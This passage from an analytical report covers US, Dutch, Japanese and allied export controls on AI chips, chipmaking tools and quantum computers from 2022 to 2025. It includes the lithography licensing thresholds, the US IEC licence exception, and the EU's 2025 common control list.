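The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the chip control as "unilateral". It promised to replace the control with an agreed one if an international regime adopted controls on the same technology, and it made a similar promise about the tools. BIS said in its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), that the Commerce Department had "briefed and consulted with close allies and partners", and Estevez spoke of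 continuing to coordinate with them.

According to JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China*, Estevez said in an interview on 27 October that BIS felt it had to issue the rule when it did for national security reasons, and he discussed negotiations on similar controls with allies, particularly the Netherlands. At a public briefing two weeks earlier, BIS had tied the rules to Jake Sullivan's aim of keeping as large a lead as possible, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

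Many companies objected that BIS should have secured international agreement first, and one wanted the tool controls to wait until Wassenaar had approved an American proposal. BIS replied in October 2023 that the urgency of the threat justified controls "pending adoption through the Wassenaar Arrangement". In effect, it drafted its rule as if Wassenaar would soon adopt the controls. It moved the tools from their own entry into the existing entries for chipmaking equipment, and began controlling them for "national security" reasons, the category it normally uses for Wassenaar items.

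That was optimistic, given Russia's reported vetoes that year, but it fit the 2018 Act's preference for multilateral controls. In its replies to the companies, BIS said it acted alone because the matter was urgent, and did not mention Russia.

### Why the tools needed allies

The United States could control AI chips on its own because no allied firm sold a close substitute, and the foreign direct product rule would probably have covered any new one.

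The American position in chipmaking tools was strong but less secure. Nearly every Chinese chip factory used American machines, and CSIS reports that the eleven listed types had no foreign substitute. Some companies disputed this to BIS. One argued that factories had used tungsten deposition machines for more than two decades, on chips of 90 nanometres and larger, and that firms outside the United States sold machines covered by the same entry. Companies that lose sales have an interest in saying this, but BIS did narrow the tungsten entry in 2023.

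According to CSIS, the October rules could have created rivals for American toolmakers even in specialities where they had none in 2022. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had the skills to enter these specialities but little reason to try, because they would have had to spend billions of dollars on research to win a small and unprofitable share from an established leader. The rules removed that leader from the Chinese market, so a Japanese firm could hope to have a large and growing market to itself, use the profits to improve its machines, and then compete with the Americans elsewhere.

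CSIS estimates that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American tools by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. CSIS gives no calculation for the shorter figure, and replacements might well have taken longer to develop, since CSIS itself describes some of these tools as among the most complicated machines in the world economy. Even so, each new Dutch or Japanese product would have taken customers from American firms and weakened the control.

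Lithography was a more immediate problem because the Netherlands and Japan together had more than 99 per cent of the world market for the machines that project circuit patterns onto wafers, and the eleven American entries included none of these machines. BIS had written a foreign direct product rule for chips but not for foreign chipmaking tools as a class. Chinese factories could therefore keep ordering advanced DUV machines from ASML and Nikon, subject only to Dutch and Japanese law.

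The United States therefore needed its allies to stop their firms from replacing American tools and to restrict advanced lithography machines that American firms did not make.

### The gamble of moving first

CSIS calls the decision to act before the allies had agreed "a major diplomatic gamble". If the Netherlands and Japan had refused to follow, American toolmakers would have lost much of their Chinese revenue and faced stronger competitors, and China would still have obtained the equipment.

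Speed was one reason to take the risk. Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could in anticipation of controls. BIS argued that even a six-month delay between announcing the rules and enforcing them would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Negotiating first would have caused at least a comparable delay, and news of the talks might have leaked.

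This argument is strong for American tools and AI chips but does not work for lithography. The rules did not stop Chinese purchases of Dutch and Japanese machines, and they showed buyers clearly what Washington would try to restrict next. Moving first cut off the American supply early, but it probably also made Chinese buyers hurry to buy the Dutch and Japanese machines while they could.

According to CSIS, the United States also wanted to show that it would not ask its allies to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself. After 7 October, American officials in The Hague or Tokyo could point to sales that American companies had already given up. But the United States had made this concession before getting one in return, and the Netherlands and Japan now stood to gain more by refusing, since their firms could take over the abandoned business.

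The practical objection is an old one. From 1969 Congress required the president to consider whether other countries sold the same goods before controlling them and, if they did, to coordinate with allies. According to Casey, coordination stops the target from buying elsewhere and keeps American exporters from losing business to competitors under looser rules. Companies told BIS in their comments that American exporters had already begun to lose business, as foreign firms redesigned products to remove American parts and escape American jurisdiction. BIS acknowledged the risk and promised narrower controls.

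Allies could make a different complaint, that Washington had presented them with a finished policy. It had briefed them but gave them no power to change or delay the rules. In CoCom or the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Dutch and Japanese delegations would have argued over each limit before it took effect. Instead, BIS chose the 14 nanometre and 128-layer thresholds, put the tool controls into force on the day it announced them, and then sought matching rules from governments whose companies had not shaped the original. One commenter warned BIS that alienating allies by acting unilaterally would make it harder for the United States to keep its lead.

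The details of the rules support part of this complaint. BIS promised case-by-case treatment for allied companies' plants in China but worked out the terms only afterwards, so firms with billions of dollars invested there were negotiating exceptions to a rule that already bound them. Shortly after 7 October, BIS gave Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers one-year permissions to keep supplying their Chinese factories with American tools. In February 2023 Estevez was still discussing with such companies how advanced those factories would be allowed to become, and he expected to set a cap.

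It is hard to know whether earlier talks would have gone better. The EUV dispute suggests that quiet persuasion could work, but ASML had not yet delivered any EUV machines to China, whereas its trade in DUV machines there was established. Talks on restricting DUV machines might have dragged on for years if the United States had still been selling its own advanced tools to the same factories.

CSIS concluded in early 2023 that the gamble had succeeded, because the Netherlands and Japan had agreed in late January to join the controls. Neither government had published its rules at that point.

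## The 2023 understanding with the Netherlands and Japan

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached agreement in late January 2023, and the two allies then had to turn it into national law. Japan's controls on chipmaking tools took effect on 23 July, nine and a half months after the American rules of October 2022, and the Dutch controls took effect on 1 September, almost eleven months after the American rules. The delay gave Chinese buyers a long time to order Dutch and Japanese machines. BIS had considered even a six-month delay too risky for its own controls.

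The United States, the Netherlands and Japan did not publish what they agreed in 2023. Outsiders know about it mainly from the rules that followed and from people who spoke to CSIS.

### What each side wanted

The United States wanted its allies to close the two gaps in its October rules, the replacement of American tools and the sale of advanced lithography machines. People with knowledge of the agreement confirmed to CSIS that it covered both. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a later CSIS paper, quotes an American official who had told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

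The United States was interested in restricting the allies' lithography machines before Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan move towards refusing China both EUV and immersion DUV machines. An immersion machine has a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets it print finer patterns than a "dry" machine using the same light. The commission expected the restrictions to slow Chinese production of 7 and 5 nanometre chips.

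The negotiators had to decide which lithography machines to restrict. EUV machines were an easy choice because the Dutch had stopped licensing them for China in 2019. The oldest designs, from the 1980s, are no use for advanced chips. Immersion machines and two older kinds of dry DUV machine fell between these extremes. CSIS predicted that the three governments would extend controls to immersion machines but not to dry ones, partly because a narrow control would be easier for the rest of Europe to accept. The published rules later matched this prediction.

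The allies' aims are less well documented. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced export controls on semiconductor manufacturing equipment* lists three that the Dutch government gave in March 2023: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependencies and to maintain Dutch technological leadership. The last is close to Jake Sullivan's aim for the United States.

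The Netherlands and Japan would have gained little from a control that shifted their firms' sales to a Chinese competitor. The most likely competitor was Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), whose best dry machines were still prototypes and more than 15 years behind Dutch and Japanese ones. In December 2022, the month before the talks ended, the US Commerce Department put SMEE on its export blacklist, which made it harder for the company to buy foreign light sources and mirrors. CSIS thinks this probably helped persuade both countries.

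### Why there was no text

Some officials told CSIS that the result was an "understanding" rather than a formal deal, because they still had details to work out. CSIS thought the governments were also keeping quiet, hoping to avoid Chinese retaliation, and it credited the Biden administration with respecting its allies' wish for secrecy.

The agreement may have included terms that governments do not normally publish. For example, the Dutch government could start refusing certain applications by default, instead of judging them case by case, without changing any published rule. Such a change could matter as much to an exporter as the list itself.

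A signed text might also have caused domestic political problems. The Dutch coalition had a thin majority, and ASML said it believed parliament would have to pass new laws. The government had not indicated that it needed new laws, and it eventually used its existing powers. A document about exports to China would have made it harder for ministers in both countries to present their rules, as they later did, as aimed at no particular state.

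Nobody outside the three governments can tell whether each one did what it promised. When the Dutch rules appeared in June 2023, Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* cited a Reuters report that the United States was not satisfied with them. The Dutch may have done less than they agreed to, or the United States may have wanted more than it obtained in January.

### The Dutch regulation of 2023

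Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, announced the controls on 8 March in her *Letter to parliament on additional export control measures* (2023). The letter called them "national additional export control measures", according to WorldECR's *Dutch confirm additional semiconductor export controls* (2023). BBC's *US-China chip war* noted that the minister referred to the "geopolitical context" without naming China or ASML.

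The regulation appeared on 30 June in the government gazette, the Staatscourant, as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). It forbids anyone to export the listed items from the Netherlands without a licence from the minister. Its six equipment entries cover:

- lithography machines that meet the limits described below
- EUV pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off the mask in an EUV machine
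- equipment for making those pellicles
- machines that deposit, one atomic layer at a time, the metals that set the voltage at which a transistor switches
- machines that grow crystalline layers of silicon or silicon-germanium at 685 °C or less
- machines that use plasma to fill the narrow gaps between metal lines with insulating material

The regulation also covers specially designed parts, and the software and technology for developing, making or using the equipment. Bits&Chips reported that it affected ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, as well as ASML.

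An exporter has to name the destination, the recipient and the end user. The minister can attach conditions to a licence, and can withdraw it later for reasons of foreign or security policy. The government expected 24 applications at first and then about 20 a year, from very few companies.

In the government's announcement, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), Schreinemacher said the measure rested on "national security grounds" and that firms would have time to adapt. According to the regulation's explanatory note, advanced chips can contribute to weapons systems, including weapons of mass destruction, so the government needs to check the end user in advance. The note does not repeat the aims of avoiding dependence and keeping a technological lead, probably because of the regulation's legal basis.

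### Articles 9 and 10 of the EU regulation

EU law gives a member state two main ways to control exports of unlisted goods on its own. One is Article 4 of the Dual-Use Regulation, a catch-all for items that may contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them, and for some military uses. In early 2023 CSIS expected the Dutch to use Article 4, and suggested that BIS had stressed China's nuclear programme partly to remind them of that option.

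The Dutch used Article 9 instead. It lets a member state ban the export of unlisted items or require a licence for it, for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism, or human rights. A government can therefore adopt a list of machines without linking each sale to a weapons programme, and exporters know in advance what needs a licence. But keeping a commercial lead is not a permitted reason, so the Dutch had to justify their list on public security grounds.

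Under Article 9, Schreinemacher needed the consent of neither Russia, whose veto she had feared at Wassenaar, nor the other EU governments.

The Dutch regulation, however, treats only shipments out of the EU as exports, and it does not bind companies exporting from Germany or Belgium. Article 10 partly fills this gap. Once a member state adopts a list under Article 9 and the European Commission publishes it, the authorities in another member state can require a licence for the same items. They do this by telling the exporter that the items are or may be intended for a use that raises concerns about public security or human rights.

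If a German firm had an order from a Chinese chipmaker for a deposition machine that met the Dutch definition, it would not need a licence merely because the machine was on the Dutch list. The German authorities would have to learn of the order, decide that the use was worrying and tell the firm that it needed a licence. Article 10 therefore works much like a catch-all, which also depends on somebody knowing about the sale. This limitation made little difference to lithography, because ASML had no rival elsewhere in the EU for the machines in question. It mattered more for tools and parts that firms in several member states could make.

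### Japan's 23 items

Japan moved faster than the Netherlands and listed more equipment. METI, its trade ministry, published a draft rule on 31 March 2023, took comments for a month and issued the final rule on 23 May. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023) explains that METI had to amend only a ministerial ordinance because the cabinet order already covered chipmaking equipment in general terms. The amendment raised the number of controlled categories of this equipment from 10 to 33.

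METI's overview of the amendment (2023) sorts the 23 new items by the step of chipmaking they serve:

| Step | New items |
| --- | --- |
| Depositing thin films | 11 |
| Lithography | 4 |
| Etching | 3 |
| Cleaning | 3 |
| Heat treatment | 1 |
| Inspection | 1 |

This range reflects both Japan's industry and the American wish to prevent Japanese firms from replacing American suppliers. Deposition tools make up almost half the list, and all eleven tools that BIS had singled out in October 2022 were deposition machines. American firms also specialise in etching, where Japanese firms might have taken over their lost sales.

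METI wrote that the new controls were meant to "complement" the Wassenaar Arrangement and took account of recent export controls in other countries. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises exporters on security controls, reported that the government had exchanged views with allies and obtained their understanding before announcing the plan. In its summary of the draft, *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), CISTEC described the plan as a first step in the cooperation among like-minded countries that a Japanese advisory committee had proposed in 2021.

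The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, was more guarded. He said in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023) that Japan did not intend to follow the United States and that, because the measure covered all regions, "we do not have any particular country in mind". He added that the measure was not an export ban and that Japan would permit exports that carried no risk of military use.

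The list applies to every destination, but the licensing procedure varies. Exporters can ship the new items to 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, under a simplified procedure. Shipments to China need individual permission, according to Jiji Press (2023), whose headline, *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭*, states that the ministry had exports to China in mind. Nakagawa and colleagues describe one possible exception, a licence covering repeated sales to a customer with which the exporter has a continuing relationship. Either way, METI could examine Chinese buyers closely without mentioning them in the list.

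Japan had reasons to prefer a measure that named no target. Its control lists describe goods and normally apply worldwide, so a list for China alone would have been unusual. Such a measure was also easier to reconcile with Nishimura's statement that Japan's export controls followed international rules, and with the promise in the Wassenaar Arrangement not to act against any state or group of states. It gave China less official reason to retaliate, although its foreign ministry protested within days.

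### How one constant decides which machines need a licence

The two allies brought immersion DUV machines under control by changing a number in the Wassenaar formula for the finest line a machine can print:

smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The wavelength and the aperture are properties of the machine. K stands for the rest of the printing process, including the design of the mask and the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. A better process has a lower K, and the physical limit for a single exposure is about 0.25. The best immersion machines have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, which gives:

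- with K = 0.35: 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 50.0 nanometres
- with K = 0.25: 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 35.7 nanometres

A licence is required at 45 nanometres or less, so the same machine needs one only in the second case.

The Wassenaar entry uses a constant of 0.35 to calculate the smallest feature, as does Westcon-Comstor's copy of the American list. All the Dutch regulations from 2023 to 2025 use 0.25, and so does the entry Japan added in 2023. Japan also kept its older entry based on the Wassenaar text, which still had 0.35 in CISTEC's copy of the ordinance from April 2026. A Japanese exporter therefore does the calculation twice, once with each constant, to find out which entry applies.

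Lowering K to 0.25 had the same effect as keeping it at 0.35 and raising the limit from 45 to 63 nanometres. It also separated immersion machines from dry ones. With K at 0.25, a 193 nanometre machine needs an aperture of at least 1.07 to reach the limit, and a dry machine cannot achieve this because the aperture of a lens working in air cannot exceed 1. With K at 0.35, the machine would need an aperture of 1.50, more than a lens working in water can achieve, so the Wassenaar entry could never have covered a 193 nanometre machine that used water.

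The formula describes a single exposure, but factories can print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis argued that immersion machines, dry machines and even some that use a longer wavelength could get below 45 nanometres this way. CSIS accepted that this might be possible in theory but thought it would be extremely hard to make advanced chips at a competitive cost and in useful numbers using only old equipment.

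Repeated exposures work only if each pattern lines up with the last. The Dutch therefore added a second test, "dedicated chuck overlay", which measures how accurately a machine places a new pattern on one it has already printed. In 2023 the Dutch controlled immersion machines only if this figure was 1.50 nanometres or less. According to Bits&Chips, this covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later models. Older immersion models could print lines just as fine by the formula, but they aligned them less accurately and needed no Dutch licence.

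Japan's entry had no overlay test at first, so it covered every immersion machine that met the formula. In its detailed comments on the draft (April 2023), CISTEC asked whether METI should add an overlay test, with future agreement in the international regimes in mind. METI did not change the entry until the following year.

| Type of machine | Wassenaar entry | Japan, from July 2023 | Netherlands, from September 2023 | Both countries, from September 2024 |
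| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV | Licence | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Immersion DUV, overlay of 1.50 nm or less | None | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Immersion DUV, overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | None | Licence | None | Licence |
| Immersion DUV, overlay above 2.40 nm | None | Licence | None | None |
| Dry DUV | None | None | None | None |

For about a year, Japan required licences for a class of machine that the Netherlands did not control, although both had joined the same understanding and used the same constant.

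### The changes of 2024 and 2025

The two countries closed this gap by adopting the same overlay limit. On 7 September 2024, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2024) extended the Dutch control to machines with an overlay of up to 2.40 nanometres. The next day, Japan narrowed its control to machines at or below that figure.

Other changes matched too. Both countries had controlled a type of atomic-layer deposition machine if a container inside it was designed to run above 45 °C, and both lowered that threshold to 30 °C. For machines that fill gaps with insulating material, Japan replaced its minimum depth of 50 nanometres with the ratio of depth to width that the Dutch already used. The two governments are very unlikely to have chosen such details independently in the same week. In its slides on the 2024 amendment, METI said that it had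 considered other countries' recent controls and wanted a level playing field. Officials were evidently still coordinating technical limits more than a year and a half after the January talks, though they published no joint list.

Reinette Klever, by then the Dutch trade minister, said that technological advances had increased the security risks of exporting the machines, in the government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). The extension also settled who issued the licences. American rules already covered some of ASML's older immersion machines, so the US and Dutch governments had been dividing the licensing decisions. From September 2024 the Dutch decided on the whole immersion range, as van Gerven (2024) reported in *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules*. The Netherlands regained this authority over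 its exports in return for adopting a stricter rule.

The new rule took effect the day after publication, which left Chinese customers almost no time to rush through orders. In 2023, companies had had two months' notice. The government expected only nine extra applications at first and five a year after that.

A broader extension followed on 1 April 2025, in *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2025). It added several more types of deposition machine, cleaning equipment and two kinds of measuring tool. One kind finds defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on a patterned wafer, and the other checks how well successive patterns line up. The Dutch also began controlling software that optimises masks for DUV machines.

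One of the new entries covers equipment designed to increase the number of wafers an immersion machine processes per hour by at least 1 per cent. Without this control, a Chinese factory that could not buy another machine could have made up part of the shortfall by speeding up the machines it already had. The entry is not a general ban on maintenance, which later became a separate dispute between Washington and its allies.

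In November 2025 the Netherlands removed the most accurate immersion machines, EUV pellicles and three of the deposition tools from 2023 from its national list because the EU's common list now included them, in *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Staatscourant, 2025). The older immersion machines stayed on the national list, along with most of the items added in April. Since then, every EU country has required a licence for an immersion machine with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres, but only the Netherlands lists one with an overlay of 2 nanometres. Elsewhere in the EU, that machine needs a licence only if the authorities intervene under Article 10 or a catch-all.

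### How the allied rules differed from the American ones

The allied lists covered much of the same equipment as the American one, but they worked differently. The table compares the equipment rules as they stood at the end of 2023.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items | Listed tools, plus any item under American jurisdiction for an advanced Chinese chip plant | Six equipment entries, with related software and technology | 23 equipment items, with related software and technology |
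| Destinations | China, Macau and 21 other countries under a US arms embargo | All countries outside the EU | All countries, with simpler licences for 42 countries and regions |
| End users | Blacklist that includes Chinese chip and AI firms | No blacklist under export control law | List limited to weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| Published licensing policy | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned plants | No presumption stated | Permission if there is no risk of military use |

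The American figure of 21 further countries dates from the October 2023 revision, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). BIS also added more types of tool to its list in that revision, after the Netherlands and Japan had published their own lists.

The widest gap concerned ordinary equipment. American rules restricted sales of both ordinary equipment and specialised tools to advanced Chinese plants. A Japanese firm could sell the same plants a general-purpose tool without a licence if it was not a listed item and American rules did not apply to it. Japan had no power to require a licence merely because a plant made advanced chips. A CSIS survey of allied law found that the catch-all controls of American allies generally apply only to weapons of mass destruction and military uses, with the EU as a possible exception. The January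 understanding could therefore stop Dutch and Japanese firms from replacing the most specialised American tools, but not all the other equipment that American firms had stopped selling.

The allies also lacked some of the other American legal powers. EU countries could restrict a named Chinese chipmaker only through sanctions. Neither ally had an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, or of the rule that restricts what Americans may do for Chinese chip plants. CSIS nonetheless concluded that missing legal powers only partly explain why the allies did less, since they can usually add items to their own control lists. Their willingness to impose controls and their capacity to enforce them also matter.

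Licensing policy is the hardest part to compare, because most of it is secret. Bits&Chips wrote in 2023 that everyone expected the Dutch to refuse licences for ASML's best immersion machines to Chinese customers. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which favours tighter controls, complains that the restrictions on advanced DUV machines applied only to certain Chinese firms and that others in China could still buy them. It found that more than half of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024 went to China. But the older immersion models needed no Dutch licence until September that year, so the figure does not show that the Dutch were lenient with applications.

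## Shared control lists agreed without Russia, 2024 to 2026

The 2023 understanding linked three governments with large toolmaking industries. During 2024 a bigger group adopted controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and other technologies missing from the Wassenaar list, apparently in most cases because Russia had objected. They did this without signing a treaty or setting up a new body. The United States connected the national lists by waiving its licence requirement for exports to countries with matching controls, and the EU later added many of the same items to its common list.

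People have used "Wassenaar minus one" to mean either removing Russia from the Arrangement or carrying on without its consent while it stays. According to CSIS, American and EU officials discussed both options in January 2024 at a meeting of their Trade and Technology Council. So far governments have carried on without Russia's consent but have not removed it.

### The national lists of 2024

The Netherlands and Spain started early. Their national lists of 2023 covered equipment for making chips and quantum computers, according to VATupdate's *Trade controls the European Commission publishes a summary of national control lists* (2023). CSIS gives this sequence for the following year:

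| Date in 2024 | Country | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 February | France | Controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors |
| 11 March | United Kingdom | Controls on quantum computing, semiconductors and additive manufacturing |
| 19 June | Canada | Controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors |
| 1 July | Italy | National list with stricter controls on semiconductors and quantum technologies |
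| 1 August | Spain | Stricter dual-use rules |
| 14 August | Australia | Updated control list |
| 6 September | United States | Controls on quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, gate-all-around transistors and additive manufacturing |
| 7 September | Netherlands | Wider controls on chipmaking equipment |
| 8 September | Japan | Controls on semiconductors, quantum computing and electron microscopes |
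| 15 September | Finland | New export control act takes effect |
| 3 October | Norway | Controls on "critical goods and technologies" |

This time six allies published their controls before BIS did, whereas in October 2022 the United States acted first and asked its allies to follow.

The lists are too similar for coincidence. The British regulations, *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, created an entry for chips built to work at extremely low temperatures and excluded those that an older entry, 3A001.a.2, already covered. The American rule, published months later, describes the same chips in almost the same words, with the same exclusion. Both governments probably copied text that experts had negotiated at Wassenaar. That would fit Valdis Dombrovskis's remark that members had agreed controls there but could not formally adopt them.

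Ministries described their lists as repairs to the existing system. CSIS quotes the United Kingdom as wanting to "address weaknesses in the multilateral system" and Japan as wanting to "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement". Norway argued that a control works only if many countries have it, since buyers otherwise go elsewhere. Governments could do all this without naming China. The British entry, for instance, bans unlicensed exports to any destination.

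### How the American licence exception works

The American rule of 6 September 2024 is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). It created an exception called Implemented Export Controls, or IEC. The law firm Covington, in Covington's *US implements plurilateral export controls framework and additional controls* (2024), describes it as a framework for controls that allies adopt outside a multilateral regime. An item and a country qualify in four steps:

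1. BIS lists the item and requires a licence to export it to every country, allies included. It marks the entry as eligible for the exception. Most such entries have a 9 as their third digit, such as 4A906 for quantum computers, to separate them from entries agreed in the regimes.
2. Another government puts the same item on its own control list.
3. BIS compares the technical limits. If they "substantially align" with the American ones, it adds the country to a public table, but only for that item.
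4. Exporters can then send the item to that country without an American licence, and can move it between the countries listed for it.

An exporter shipping to any other country has to apply for a licence. BIS presumes approval for a group of countries that are mostly Wassenaar members, excluding Russia. It presumes refusal for China, Russia and other countries that it considers a security concern or that are under an American arms embargo. It judges applications for the rest case by case.

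An American company could therefore send a quantum computer to France without a licence from the first day. To send one to South Korea, which was not in the table, the company had to apply for a licence but could expect approval. An application for China would almost certainly have failed.

The exception rewards a government for copying the American technical limits but does not require it to copy American licensing policy, a weakness it shares with Wassenaar entries. A country could list quantum computers, qualify for the exception and still approve sales to China that BIS would refuse. BIS could presumably then remove the country from the table, but the rule sets no test of how partners use their lists.

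The benefit is also modest, because most eligible partners would have received American licences anyway. The exception mainly saves their suppliers paperwork and delay. It cannot have been the main reason for the French, British or Canadian lists, which came months earlier, though BIS had been in "extensive discussions with international partners" and those governments may have known the exception was coming. It may have mattered more to governments that joined later.

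BIS promised to seek multilateral agreement on the new controls, as the 2018 Act requires, and did not present the new lists as a replacement for Wassenaar. It also gave the items a second legal label, "regional stability", which it does not normally need for items that a regime has unanimously agreed to control. Because of that label, American screening of foreign investment covers companies that make the items.

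### Quantum computers, chip tools and metal printers

The rule added 18 entries and revised nine. The most elaborate entry covers quantum computers, which store information in units called qubits. BIS measured these computers by how many qubits are connected and fully controllable, and by how often a basic operation on two of them goes wrong. It used both measures because a small machine with very accurate qubits may be easier to enlarge than a bigger machine with less accurate ones.

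Export controls on quantum computers start at 34 qubits. A 34-qubit machine needs a licence only if its error rate is very low, and BIS thought such a machine showed "a high level of technological sophistication". The error threshold rises with the number of qubits, because larger machines can tolerate more errors and still correct them. It levels off at one error in a hundred operations at around 2,000 qubits.

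BIS also listed what a laboratory would need to build such computers, including powerful cooling systems, equipment for testing chips at very low temperatures and specially purified silicon and germanium. The low-temperature chips on the British and American lists are also useful for building these computers. They work at no more than 4.5 degrees above absolute zero, so engineers can place them beside the qubits instead of running many cables into the refrigerator.

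For conventional chips, the rule covers two kinds of dry etching machine, which remove material with gas or plasma. One kind cuts straight down, and the other can also cut sideways, which is needed to make gate-all-around transistors. The rule also covers EUV masks, electron microscopes designed for imaging chips, and software that reconstructs a chip's circuit from the images. BIS listed the microscopes and software to protect chip innovation in the United States and other supplier countries from reverse engineering. That purpose is closer to Jake Sullivan's aim of keeping a technological lead than to Wassenaar's concern with military build-ups.

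Another entry covers the know-how for manufacturing gate-all-around transistors, including the settings for individual production steps, but not chip designs. Russia had accepted a control on the design software for these transistors in late 2021, so the allies control that software through Wassenaar and the manufacturing know-how outside it.

The remaining entries cover advanced 3D printers for metal parts and the technology for coating heat-resistant ceramics in jet engines. BIS linked the printers to aircraft, missiles and propulsion.

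The scheme did not cover AI chips. BIS deleted an old entry for neural network chips because its October 2022 entry already covered chips for machine learning, but it did not make the 2022 entry eligible for the exception. The most likely reason is that few partners had an equivalent control to recognise. The United States could control these chips even without equivalent controls in partner countries.

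The new controls could have disrupted American laboratories, because American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen as an export, even inside the United States. More than half of American degrees related to quantum information go to temporary residents. BIS therefore gave general permission for quantum researchers from China and similar countries, subject to annual reports. It also allowed existing work on gate-all-around technology to continue with certain partners in country groups that include South Korea and Taiwan, neither of which qualified for the exception.

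### Which countries qualified

Eight foreign countries qualified for at least one item on 6 September 2024: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United Kingdom. BIS added Denmark and Finland on 17 September, Norway on 1 November, and the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovenia on 2 December. The version of the table issued that day, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), therefore has 14 foreign countries, but the number varies a good deal by item:

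| Item | Countries on 6 September 2024 | Countries on 2 December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantum computers | 7 | 14 |
| Dry etching machines | 8 | 14 |
| Electron microscopes for chips | 7 | 14 |
| Gate-all-around manufacturing technology | 7 | 13 |
| Cooling systems for quantum computers | 3 | 6 |
| EUV masks | 2 | 5 |
| 3D printers for metal parts | 2 | 5 |

Only Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom qualified for licence-free exports of every listed item. For example, an American firm could send a quantum computer to Germany without a licence, but needed one to send any of the listed metal printers there. Governments seem to have agreed more readily on quantum computers than on the wider range of related equipment and materials.

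The table closely follows national law. At first Japan qualified only for etching machines and related software, because it had added etching equipment to its own list in 2023. Japan's new rule came out on 8 September, and nine days later BIS added Japan to the table for quantum computers, microscopes and gate-all-around technology. The Netherlands had taken part in the 2023 understanding but did not qualify until December, because its earlier lists had mainly covered other tools.

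South Korea's absence is the most surprising. It is a Wassenaar member and has some of the world's largest chipmakers, and CSIS says a smaller successor group should include it. Taiwan is missing too, and it does not benefit from the presumption of approval either.

### Why national lists left a gap in the EU

Separate national lists are a poor fit for the EU's single market, in which most dual-use goods move between member states without a licence. If France listed a quantum computer and a neighbouring member state did not, a French firm would need a licence to ship the machine to China, but could normally send it to an affiliate in the neighbouring state without one. The affiliate could then export it under that state's rules.

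Dombrovskis gave this as his example of a loophole when he argued for a single EU list in 2024. Article 10 of the Dual-Use Regulation helps only when the authorities in the second state learn of the sale.

Business groups mostly wanted common rules too, but disagreed about how to get them. CSIS reports that VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 German and other European engineering companies, urged governments to put the texts discussed at Wassenaar into force even if Russia vetoed them. Two Swedish industry associations preferred a separate EU regime. The Confederation of Finnish Industries blamed the stalled Wassenaar list for a growing number of uncoordinated national decisions, and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU worried about smaller firms that had to follow several sets of rules.

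There was also a diplomatic argument for a common list. A country with its own list faces pressure from Washington to extend it and from Beijing to drop it, as the Dutch had found. A common list spreads that pressure across 27 governments. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* also points out this benefit.

### The legal basis for the EU's 2025 list

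In May 2024 ministers discussed a new law that would let the EU add items temporarily without Wassenaar's approval. The Commission instead used its existing power under Article 17(1) of the Dual-Use Regulation, which lets it amend the common list in line with commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the export control regimes. According to Helder's *EU updates dual-use export control list*, the Commission's White Paper of January 2024 had already pointed to this article.

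The phrase can be read in two ways. On a narrow reading, it covers only commitments the regime has adopted, so a Russian veto at Wassenaar also stops the Commission. On a broader reading, it also covers commitments that the EU's governments accepted as members, even if the regime as a whole did not. The Commission chose the broader reading. The explanatory memorandum in its *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) states that the power includes certain commitments made by Wassenaar members that the Arrangement has "not yet" added to its list.

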